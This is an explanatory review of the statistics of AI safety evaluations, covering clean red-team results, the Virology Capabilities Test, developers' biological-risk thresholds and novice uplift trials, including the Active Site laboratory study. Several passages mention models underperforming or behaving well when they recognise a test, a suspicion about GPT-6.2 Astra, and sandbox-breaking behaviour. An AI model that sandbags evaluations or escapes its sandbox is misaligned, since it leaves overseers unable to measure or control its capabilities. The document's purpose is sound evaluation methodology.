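When the grader flags nothing, the Rogan-Gladen formula doesn't help, because it gives zero or a negative number however many harmful answers the grader missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, describes a batch in which the grader reported no problems, although it caught only about a fifth of them overall.

Evaluators can still work out how high the rate might be. If the grader flags a share f of answers in the long run, and the answers are independent, the chance of no flags in n answers is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of f at which this chance falls to 5%:

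(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, which is also where the rule of three gets its name. For 520 prompts, the limit is 0.57%, or about one in 174.

The 0.57% limit applies to the flagged rate. If the grader catches 80% of harmful answers, the true rate of harmful answers could be as high as 0.57%/0.8, or about 0.7%. If it catches only 23%, as WildGuard did on the Chinese answers, the true rate could be as high as 2.5%. False flags do not weaken these limits, since they can only raise the flagged rate.

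A clean result also gives information about the grader. If its specificity on these answers were 98%, the chance of no false flags in 520 harmless answers would be about one in 37,000. A clean result therefore shows that the grader wrongly flags these answers less often than those used to measure its specificity, perhaps because most of these are plain refusals. This means the sensitivity figure also comes from a different kind of answer and may not apply.

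### Kaur's limit on clean results

The rule of three says which harm rates remain plausible. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from July 2026, asks how far a clean result should move someone who is undecided between two particular rates. One is an elevated rate p, and the other is an acceptable rate rp, where r is usually one half. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is

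Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ

and multiplying the prior odds that the model has the elevated rate by Λ gives the new odds. With 520 prompts and rates of 1% and 0.5%, Λ is 0.073, so the odds of the elevated rate fall about fourteenfold. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ is 0.77, and the odds hardly change. A clean result is weak evidence about rare harms because even the more dangerous model would probably have produced one.

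Kaur turns the formula round to find how many prompts a clean result needs:

| Elevated rate | To halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold | For a chance below 5% that a model with the elevated rate passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 | 299,572 |

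The required reduction in the odds that a model is dangerous depends on the stakes. If evaluators start from even odds, and releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, Kaur's rule requires the odds of danger to fall by a factor of 100 before release.

The number of prompts also limits how low a rate a clean result can usefully test. The lowest such rate is approximately −ln τ / (N(1 − r)), where N is the largest number of prompts evaluators can afford to run and τ is the required likelihood ratio. With 100,000 prompts, r = 0.5 and τ = 0.5, it is about 1.4 in 100,000. For rates below this, according to Kaur, evaluators should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

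The floor depends heavily on the required reduction in the odds and the number of prompts. Halving the odds is a very modest requirement, and requiring a tenfold cut would raise the floor to 4.6 in 100,000. Using a million prompts would lower the floor tenfold. Kaur does not claim that any particular biological or chemical risk lies below the floor, since nobody has measured those rates.

Kaur also argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than one observed failure. In the example given, with 520 prompts and a harm rate of 1%, the clean result carries 1.4 times as much weight. But both results in this example favour the safer model, because a model with a 1% rate would be expected to fail about five times in 520 prompts, and one with a 0.5% rate two or three times. A single failure counts against the model and still carries less weight than a clean result only for elevated rates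 between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

Finally, Kaur compares eight published test suites with these requirements. Seven have at least 299 prompts, enough that a model with a 1% harm rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing without a single failure. A model with a 0.1% harm rate would pass AdvBench 59% of the time. Comparing two models takes more prompts, about 3,700 for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%. None of the suites has that many. AdvBench has a 23% chance of detecting the fall and HarmBench 19%.

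This audit considers only the number of prompts in each suite and applies the same assumed harm rates to all eight. For XSTest, it counts 250 harmless prompts that test whether models refuse too much, and it also includes SafetyBench, which consists of multiple-choice questions. The percentages therefore don't measure whether a suite contains the right questions.

### Testing the assumptions

Kaur, the preprint's only author, works at the research laboratory of the security firm APIsec. This matters more for the assumptions than for the formulas, which Kaur calls elementary and anyone can check.

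One assumption behind the rule of three is that the prompts are independent trials. Test designers often write many variants of a few templates, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the others. Kaur's correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same template. With 25 variants per template and a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts are equivalent to about 153 independent ones, and the rule of three gives a limit of about 2% instead of 0.6%. Kaur warns that the correction is only an approximation, but this kind of dependence always weakens a clean result.

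Repeated answers to the same prompt raise a similar difficulty. Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2 gave four problem cases among 328 prompts, with five answers collected for each prompt. In one of the four cases, about half the answers showed the problem. A user would want to know the share of answers that showed a problem, but readers can work out only the share of prompts from the published numbers.

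A more serious kind of dependence would arise if a model recognised that it was being tested and behaved well for that reason. All the prompts would then succeed or fail together, and 100,000 prompts might provide little more evidence than one.

The formulas also assume a fixed scoring rule, because they apply to the rate at which a particular grader flags answers. Zhang's experiment shows how far that rate can move when only the instructions change. If the grader catches 80% of harmful answers, Kaur's floor corresponds to a true rate of 1.7 in 100,000. A grader would rarely return a clean result on 100,000 prompts, because even with 99.9% specificity it would flag about 100 harmless answers. People would have to read those, so the scoring rule would include their judgments as well as the grader's.

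Even with independent prompts and a perfect grader, a clean result applies only to requests like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. This is unsurprising, since most users are not trying to cause harm. A comparison with real attackers' requests would be more useful, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

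Skilled testers can get more from fewer trials. A whole attempt counts as one trial, however many prompts the testers send, because they choose each prompt based on earlier answers. Suppose a team of experts would succeed in getting harmful help from 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones. One failed attempt by this team divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine, as much as about 4,400 fixed prompts would at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the team would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, a failed attempt cuts the odds by only a third. These percentages are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements. The team therefore has to succeed much more often against dangerous models than against acceptable ones, and evaluators can measure part of this by trying the team on a model they know to be dangerous.

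### Extrapolating from the worst answers

If a test is too small to contain any severe failures, evaluators can try to predict how often they would occur from milder ones. Engineers similarly estimate the height of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from a century of river levels. The method needs a grader that gives scores instead of a yes or no.

Suppose that out of 10,000 answers, 1,000 score above 5 for harmfulness, 100 above 6, 10 above 7 and none above 8. The number falls tenfold with each point. If this pattern continues, one answer in 100,000 will score above 9, the level the evaluators consider catastrophic.

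Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics behind this method, gives a general form for the tail. Under fairly broad conditions, the chance that a score which already exceeds a high threshold u also exceeds it by at least y is approximately

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets how quickly the scores thin out, and ξ sets the shape of the tail. As ξ approaches zero, the formula gives the steady tenfold fall in the example. If ξ is positive, extreme scores are more common than with a steady fall, and if it is negative, the scores have a maximum.

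Estimating σ and ξ from a handful of answers is difficult. Even if the share of answers above a given score falls by the same factor with each point, the ten answers above 7 leave that factor uncertain. A factor of five would put one answer in 25,000 above 9, and a factor of twenty would put one in 400,000 there. Evaluators can check the method by predicting the results of a larger test from a smaller one, but they can't check it for failures too rare to appear in either.

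Extrapolation also assumes that the worst failures are more extreme versions of the mild ones. But a model might give vague answers to almost every dangerous request, while an unrelated flaw in its safeguards lets it answer a few completely. The mild failures would then be little help in predicting the severe ones.

Grader errors are a particular problem in red-team tests because a search for the highest-scoring answers also finds those the grader overrates most. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after the researchers corrected for answers wrongly flagged as harmful.

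### A harmful answer is not a harm

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* reviews 210 benchmarks and finds that 81% test only risks their designers had defined in advance, and 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. A pass-or-fail test counts an insulting joke and a workable recipe for a nerve agent as one failure each. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish degrees of severity, and 14 of those justify the distinction.

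The review recommends describing these rates as observed frequencies, not as probabilities of harm, and combining them with estimates of how often users make dangerous requests. A model that gives a harmful answer to 1% of dangerous requests will give one harmful answer per million requests if one real request in 10,000 is dangerous, and ten if one in 1,000 is. Two services whose models have the same test result could therefore differ tenfold in how often they give harmful answers.

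A harmful answer is also only the first step toward harm, and the human labels do not cover the later steps. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people judged whether the model was trying to comply, and could label an answer harmful even if its instructions would have failed. The opposite error is possible too, because a user might ask fifty ordinary laboratory questions, receive answers that any grader would rightly clear, and learn more from them than from one alarming but useless recipe.

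With unlimited prompts and a perfect grader, evaluators would know exactly how often a model gives answers that experts call harmful, but not how much uplift those answers give.

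## The Virology Capabilities Test and release decisions

Developers also test a model's knowledge to judge how much uplift it could give. For biological weapons, one of the best-known tests is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Götting and colleagues published in 2025. Its 322 questions are about troubleshooting virology experiments. Virologists learn much of this in the lab because written protocols leave it out, and a lack of such practical knowledge has historically been a major barrier to making biological weapons.

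### How the test works

Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the questions cover laboratory methods that could be used for research or misuse, but exclude explicitly hazardous material. The report lists 279 questions in the full test, fewer than the original 322. Of the 279, 172 need images, which leaves 107 for a text-only version.

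Each question lists several statements, and an answer is correct only if it picks out every true statement and no false ones. To provide a baseline, experts answered questions they had not seen before. Zhang and colleagues explain that the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except AI models and their own colleagues. The experts got about 22% right.

The specialists' score is low partly because an answer counts only if all five statements are judged correctly. Someone who judges each statement correctly 74% of the time, with independent errors, gets the whole question right only 22% of the time. To score 61%, that person would have to judge about 91% of the statements correctly. Modest differences in knowledge can therefore produce large differences in scores.

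The low expert average could also mean that some of the official answers are wrong. The answer key is a reference standard that depends on the judgement of the virologists who wrote and reviewed it. But errors in the key probably don't explain most of the experts' low score, because models now agree with the key far more often than the experts do. The models could also agree with it because they have seen the answers or learned to exploit the wording of the questions.

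In 2025, the leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), even in their own specialities. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (December 2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a score of about 61%, roughly three points higher than GPT-6 Astra. The model did equally well on VCT-v2, an updated version that is harder to answer by shortcuts. Unless the new version is easier in other ways, the shortcuts it blocks contribute little to the model's score on the original.

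These scores exclude questions the model refused to answer, which can change the result substantially. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 questions and answers 50 of the other 70 correctly. It scores 50% if refusals count as wrong, 71% if they are excluded, and 80% if they count as right. The 50% figure describes what an ordinary user would get, and the 80% figure is a cautious estimate of what the model knows.

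GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI's model for approved biology laboratories, has the same weights (the numbers that determine how a model works) as GPT-6 Astra but refuses fewer questions. OpenAI tested both on a different set of questions about biological risks. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% of them and scored 63.3%, while GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% and scored 78.3%. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct, GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 85.0%. OpenAI's indicative threshold for high capability on this test is 80%, so whether GPT-Rosalind-6 reaches it depends on how evaluators treat refusals.

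### Using a low score to rule out danger

A high score doesn't show that a model is dangerous, because an attacker also needs other things, such as materials and manual skill. Low scores seemed more useful. If producing a virus requires solving problems that most non-experts can't, a model that solves fewer of them than experts do can't replace an expert's help. Developers could then conclude that the model would not make an attack by a novice much more likely. Used this way, the VCT is a rule-out test, in which a negative result, here a score below the expert average, is meant to show that a danger is absent.

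A rule-out test needs high sensitivity. Suppose 200 of 1,000 models could enable an attack, and half of the 800 harmless ones score below the experts. If the test has 99% sensitivity, two dangerous models also score below the experts, so a low-scoring model has a 0.5% chance of being dangerous (2 in 402). If the sensitivity is 70%, 60 dangerous models do, and the chance rises to 13% (60 in 460).

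Nobody has measured the VCT's sensitivity, because nobody has a set of models known to be dangerous. Even if researchers had ten such models and all ten outscored the experts, they could be 95% confident only that the sensitivity was above 74%. To show that it was above 99%, they would need 299 dangerous models without a single miss. Models from the same family also resemble one another, so each new one would add less evidence than this calculation assumes.

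One reason to doubt that the sensitivity is close to 100% is that a model doesn't have to match an expert to help a novice. Novices with only the internet scored 5.1% on the VCT in the study by Zhang and colleagues. A model that scored 15% would count as safe under the rule because it fell below the expert average, although it could answer about three times as many questions as the novice using it.

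A dangerous model might also help with something the test leaves out, such as evading the screening that synthetic DNA companies use to catch orders for dangerous sequences. SecureBio uses a separate test to measure whether an AI agent can do this. A model's knowledge is also a poor predictor of its behavior. Across 12 models, Jin and colleagues found correlations of only 0.33 to 0.56 among hazardous knowledge, resistance to manipulation and how usable the models' harmful answers were.

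Developers can raise overall sensitivity by running several tests and treating a high score on any of them as a warning. Like the either-positive rule for infections, this causes more false alarms, and it works only if the tests don't all miss the same dangerous models.

### The decisions of 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. The company could no longer rule out that its model could help a novice make a weapon, as it had for earlier models, though it had not concluded that Opus 4 could do so. In July OpenAI similarly added safeguards to ChatGPT agent as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the system had crossed the company's threshold.

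Anthropic had also run its own trials with novices. According to Zhang and colleagues, these showed notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, which contributed to the decision. But such trials were small, and some earlier ones had only eight to ten participants.

Both companies applied the rule-out argument consistently. If a low score is the reason for thinking a model is safe, a high score removes that reason without proving that the model is dangerous. But as with any warning that a developer acts on, we can't use what happened afterwards to check whether the test was right.

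The VCT also stopped being useful for this decision. Leading models have scored far above the expert average ever since, so a rise from 58% to 61% is almost no new evidence of whether a novice can get expert-level answers. Developers now have to decide whether their models can do something more harmful, and whether their safeguards work.

### What the latest system cards claim

In a system card, a developer describes a model and its safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1, which is available to the public, and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards for approved users. It uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development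 of novel weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework makes a similar distinction. A model has High capability if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It has Critical capability if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could itself carry out the whole process without human intervention.

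None of these definitions contains a number, and words such as "meaningfully" and "functionally" leave the developer to decide which test results would meet them. The definitions can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an update to the threshold for novel weapons, so a judgement that one model falls below it may not be comparable with the same judgement about an older model.

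In November Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the AI commentator thezvi, quotes some of the evidence from the model's system card. Experts worked with the model on a scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports written with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model often misjudged how novel or important an idea was.

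These results support different conclusions. thezvi agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but asks what score would have led to a different one. The time savings are estimates by graders and participants, which are weaker evidence than a comparison with teams that worked without the model.

The low feasibility scores are again a rule-out result of unknown sensitivity. Perhaps no team could write a highly feasible plan in 16 hours, however good its help. Anthropic could check this with a positive control, in which some teams work with one of the rare experts that CB-2 describes. If those teams' reports scored 8 out of 10, a score of 3 for teams using the model would be good evidence that it can't replace such an expert. If the teams with experts also scored 3, the exercise could not distinguish the model's help from an expert's.

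OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has separate biological evaluations for the High and Critical thresholds. OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold and said it was beginning to prepare for models that cross the Critical one. thezvi's review of the card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that results fell slightly on the High tests and rose slightly on the Critical tests. Among outside evaluators, Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found gains on some tests and losses on others.

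Sequitur's evaluation simulated several weeks of laboratory work on three harmless organisms. The model had to design the experiments, operate instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data without further guidance. This is much closer to laboratory work than a written exam is. However, OpenAI says it has no indicative threshold yet for concerning uplift on this task (quoted in Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*), so no result could currently count as a pass or a failure.

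OpenAI also asked two experts in pandemic science to try to get sensitive information about biological threats from a version of the model without safeguards. They found that the model struggled to combine known concepts into creative or novel threats. But OpenAI had told them to use minimal, open-ended prompts, like an adversary without specialist knowledge who is starting to look for ideas. An expert would press the model much harder, so the result is weak evidence about what an expert could achieve with it, which is what the Critical threshold is largely about.

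### Novices with and without AI models

For their novice study, Zhang and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, recruited ten people from fields such as English and philosophy. These participants answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI models and tasks with only the internet. Another 47 people, with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience, worked on long coding and design tasks. Each typically did one task, and the researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without models.

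Participants with access to models could consult several, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compare their answers. The others had to avoid all AI, including the AI summaries in search results. The researchers logged all use of models on their own platform but could not rule out use elsewhere. They considered cheating unlikely on the written tasks, because most participants worked on site for an hourly wage and earned nothing extra for correct answers.

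The overall odds ratio of 4.16 has a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Novices without models had an accuracy of 5%, so this interval corresponds to an accuracy of about 12% to 27% with models. Since only ten people answered the written questions, and some participants in the study had experience testing or prompting AI models, ordinary novices might gain less.

On the VCT, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, while experts scored 22.2%. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which has a similar format, novices scored 41.3% with models and 10.4% without, while experts scored 31.0%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The exception was a molecular biology test, on which experts scored 32.5% and novices with models scored 25.3%. These comparisons favour the novices, who had ample time, whereas the experts had at most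 half an hour per question and no AI.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, the models scored 60.5% and the assisted novices 42.2%. On the human pathogen test, the average model and the assisted novices scored almost the same. Novices may have trusted the models too little. About 83% tried to verify the models' answers, and those who deferred to the models more tended to do better.

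Deferring to a model is less safe when no one has an answer key. When novices with models reported 100% confidence, they were right only about 45% of the time. In a laboratory, they would often act on a wrong answer without suspecting it was wrong.

The rule-out argument assumes that a novice using a model can't score higher than the model does alone. This was usually true in the study, but not on Humanity's Last Exam. Even allowing for the leaked questions, that exception suggests that evaluators should test people using a model before concluding from the model's score that it offers little help.

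The study also can't show whether models with higher VCT scores give more uplift. Participants could switch between models, so the result is only an average for the models available in mid-2025. To measure how uplift varies with score, researchers would have to give separate groups models with different scores.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models' safeguards barely hindered participants, because 89.6% of those with access to models had little difficulty getting dual-use information. But this figure counts everyone who gave no indication of difficulty, whether or not they reported that the safeguards were easy to overcome. The VCT also leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so its questions may have been unlikely to trigger refusals.

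### SecureBio's case for testing models

SecureBio ranks evidence about biological risk in four tiers. Theoretical arguments, such as reasoning from the failures of past weapons programmes, are at the bottom. Tests of models come next, followed by studies in which people do real laboratory work with and without AI. Attacks and near misses are at the top. SecureBio compares tests of models to the cell experiments used in drug development, which are more informative than theory and much cheaper than trials on patients.

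SecureBio's case for the second tier is mainly practical. Evaluators can run an existing test on each new model at modest cost and compare results over several generations. Researchers might repeat a large laboratory study once a year, but developers can release a new model within months of the last one. SecureBio therefore thinks that people who dismiss tests of models are demanding better evidence than anyone can produce at the pace of AI releases. It proposes "correlates of uplift" to connect these tests to laboratory studies.

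This is a good argument for using such tests to track models. It is a weaker argument for using them to rule out danger, because a test can be cheap to run and repeatable and still miss dangerous models. SecureBio itself lists several weaknesses, which lead to different kinds of mistakes.

Leaked answers cause false alarms because a model that saw them in its training data can repeat them without being able to solve similar problems. Test designers try to prevent this by keeping some questions private and adding unique strings of text that reveal copies. A low score remains informative even if some answers have leaked, because leakage can only raise the score.

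Weak elicitation, a poor effort to draw out a model's abilities, is more dangerous because it lowers scores. An evaluator may run a test once with standard instructions, while a determined attacker can spend weeks trying different tools and prompts. Routine settings also affect scores. SecureBio corrected GPT-6 Astra's score on a test called World-Class Biology from 61.6% to 59.2% because the original run had allowed web searches and the comparison models' runs had not. A developer might also train a model to do badly on a test whose results would trigger costly safeguards, without removing the underlying ability. Models may also underperform when they recognise a test, and thezvi suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra does this.

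A test can also saturate. Once most models score highly, it no longer separates them well, and designers have to write a harder one. SecureBio points out that evaluators can still track progress by running both tests on some of the same models. But frequent replacement leaves less time to validate each test, and a new test starts without evidence that its scores predict uplift, even if they correlate well with scores on the old one.

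Danger may also increase abruptly as scores rise. Coding agents became useful very quickly once they were good enough for real software work, although their test scores had risen more steadily. If biology has a similar threshold, nobody knows what VCT score corresponds to it, and that score could be above or below the expert average.

The most basic objection is that answering questions is very different from working in a laboratory. In the Active Site trial, which measured laboratory work directly, test scores were only weakly linked to success, possibly in part because the models often gave participants incorrect advice, according to an analysis by SecureBio and RAND summarised by Homeland Security Newswire. A test closer to an attacker's real task would be more convincing, but its designers might have to keep it secret, which would make it harder for outsiders to check.

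### A false all-clear or needless restriction

Suppose a false all-clear is C times as costly as restricting a harmless model. To minimise the expected cost, a developer should restrict a model whenever the probability that it is dangerous exceeds

1 / (1 + C)

This cut-off is about 9% if C is 10 and about 0.1% if C is 1,000. In the earlier example, a low score on a test with 99% sensitivity left a 0.5% chance that the model was dangerous, so the developer could release it without extra safeguards if C were 10, but not if C were 1,000. To justify release at the higher value, the test would need a sensitivity of at least 99.8%, and evaluators would have to test about 1,500 dangerous models without missing one to demonstrate that.

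If C is large enough, this rule justifies restricting almost any model indefinitely, so developers also need to measure the harm restrictions do, including to researchers working on vaccines, diagnostics and ordinary biology. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic changed the safeguards in August 2026 so that the model blocked about 85% fewer biology requests. Anthropic wanted to block fewer harmless requests, and the model still would not help with virology or toxicology.

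Biology blocks fell by about another 40% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the newer safeguards are just as robust. If that is true, the removed blocks were unnecessary, but selective labels make this hard to confirm. Each block also inconveniences the user less than a refusal would, because Anthropic passes the request to another model, Claude Opus 5.

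SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a way to track both errors. BioTIER contains 542 prompts that experts sorted into three groups: the most dangerous topics, which SecureBio thinks developers should restrict; risky topics that verified researchers should be able to discuss; and harmless or borderline biology that should be open to everyone. One score measures how many hazardous prompts a model refuses, and another measures how many benign prompts it answers. In early November, one Anthropic model's score on benign prompts rose from about 37% to 57%. Repeated testing can reveal such changes after release, although both scores depend on the experts' opinion of which topics are dangerous.

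Developers can also keep restrictions from hindering research as much by giving approved researchers more access. Anthropic offers Mythos to organisations that pass its checks, and OpenAI requires organisations that want GPT-Rosalind-6 to show a legitimate scientific purpose and control who uses it. The system's safety then depends partly on how well the company vets its customers and which safeguards it keeps when it loosens others.

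SecureBio found a weakness of this kind before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI uses separate programs called classifiers to block dangerous requests, and it also trains the model to refuse them. When SecureBio tested an early version without the classifiers, the model refused only 2.1% of requests to help evade DNA screening, though earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request, and the versions with full safeguards had done so throughout. The model's own refusals matter because attackers may find ways around the classifiers and developers may switch them off for trusted customers.

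## The Active Site trial: novices in a laboratory with and without AI

Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a randomised trial there from June to August 2025 to find out whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. Access to AI had raised novices' odds of answering written biology questions correctly by a factor of 4.16, but a model that outscores virologists on a written test may still be little help to someone who has never grown cells in a dish. Hong and colleagues published the trial's results in February 2026.

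### How the trial worked

The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates. About half came from biology-related fields, but none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience with the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus AI models. The AI group could switch among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so the trial measured what the models could contribute rather than what an ordinary customer would get from them.

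Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the assignment, then up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The work was a model of reverse genetics, which means making a virus from its known genetic sequence. As proxies for work on a dangerous virus, Active Site set five harmless tasks:

- micropipetting, or measuring very small volumes of liquid
- cell culture, or keeping human cells alive and growing
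- molecular cloning, or joining pieces of DNA
- virus production, using a virus that does not cause disease and cannot replicate by itself
- RNA quantification, or measuring how much of a harmless RNA a sample contains

The core sequence was cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production, and the main outcome was whether a participant completed all three. Participants received goals but no protocols. They had to choose supplies from an inventory that included irrelevant items, and they could try each task as often as they liked.

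Participants knew whether they had AI, but the people who judged their work did not. Two couriers collected the samples under secret codes and shuffled the two groups' samples together before passing them on. Active Site blocked AI tools on the internet group's computers and forbade all participants to study the tasks at home. In a survey at the end, four members of the internet group admitted to having used AI at least once, and seven gave no answer. Excluding those four did not change any conclusion.

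An attacker would face difficulties that the trial's participants did not, but could also have some advantages. An attacker would have to find a laboratory and materials, which Active Site supplied, and connect steps that participants did separately. The virus in the trial is also easier to make than influenza, according to Active Site's summary for general readers, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* But an attacker could work for longer than 156 hours and might care more about succeeding than a student paid by the hour.

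### What the participants achieved

Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed the core sequence. These are the success rates for each task:

| Task | AI group (77) | Internet group (76) | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
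| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| Core sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The risk ratio is the AI group's success rate divided by the internet group's. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but every interval includes 1, so none of the differences is statistically significant.

The AI group did better than the internet group on two of the three core tasks, but only four of its members completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group. One or two lucky people could have swung this result, as Active Site points out. Active Site bases this on multiplying the chances of success in each task, which is exact only if success in one task is unrelated to success in another. If that were so, one or two people in the AI group and about one in the internet group would have completed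 all three. More people did because successes clustered in the same people, partly because participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could try virus production, and probably also because some people are better at laboratory work than others.

Differences between people mattered about as much as access to AI. In cell culture, a participant who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning had 1.9 times the odds of success, while access to AI multiplied the odds by 1.8. Within the AI group, people who used the models more did not do significantly better.

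Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

### Planned and unplanned analyses

Active Site registered the trial's main outcome before participants started work, because researchers who can choose their analysis after seeing the results can usually find a favorable result. It registered a detailed analysis plan later, during the trial but before the analysts knew who was in which group. In that plan, it switched to Fisher's exact test because so few participants had succeeded that the original test would have been unreliable. The test was one-sided, so it could show that AI helped participants but not that it hindered them.

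Active Site also changed some definitions of success. After the trial ended, but before anyone had compared the groups, it cut the required amount of virus to a fifth of the original figure because it had given participants too little DNA to reach that figure. The change can't have been meant to favour either group, but it may help explain why 14 people in the AI group succeeded at virus production while only ten reached the intermediate milestone for the same task.

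Among the planned analyses, the result most favorable to AI was in cell culture. Of the 128 participants who attended nearly all the sessions, 51 of the 64 with AI succeeded, compared with 40 of the 64 without it (p = 0.025). Among all 153 participants, the p-value was 0.059. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. However, Hong and colleagues tested four individual tasks without correcting for the number of tests, reasoning that each task measures a separate skill. A standard correction for four tests would require a p-value below 0.0125, and neither comparison meets that threshold.

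The milestones for partial success were also planned in advance. The AI group reached them more often in cell culture (75% against 64%), cloning (29% against 24%) and RNA quantification (18% against 9%), and about equally often in virus production. None of these differences was significant either.

An exploratory analysis by Hong and colleagues looks more favourable to AI. They divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. (Active Site's summary gives the step count as 16 of 17.) But the 21 steps are weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four. A group that starts better will tend to lead at later steps too, even if AI gives no further help.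 Some early steps also required very little, such as reporting that one had started.

Partial progress is a surrogate for completing the task, and it could mislead in the same way as the heart-rhythm drugs' effect on extra beats. In molecular cloning, the AI group was ahead at every step except the last, which 12 people completed, compared with 14 in the internet group. That difference could easily be chance, but it would still be risky to assume that a tool that helps more people start the task also helps more people complete it.

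After seeing how few people had succeeded, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. The model allows for differences in participants' skill and assumes that AI has similar effects on different tasks, so results from tasks with many successes inform the estimates for tasks with few. They estimate that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability that AI helps at all is about 86%.

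For the core sequence, the same statistical model gives a ratio of 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35, although the raw ratio was 0.79. The estimate is higher because the model borrows information across tasks, so cell culture, which had many successes and a lead for the AI group, pulls up the estimates for harder tasks. That would be reasonable if AI helped with all the tasks in roughly the same way, but participants' conversations with the AI models suggest it didn't. The AI models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often recommended the wrong DNA and supplies for cloning.

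Active Site reports an interval of 0.69 to 2.4 straight after the raw completion rates, but those figures match the model's estimate, not the interval from the raw counts. The ratio of 1.42 is for one task, and a modest effect on each task can compound over several. If AI multiplied the success rate by 1.42 in each of three independent tasks, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by 2.9.

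### How large an effect the trial could have missed

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will find a significant difference if a real one of a given size exists. Active Site planned for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. The experts who forecast the results also expected much higher completion rates than the trial found.

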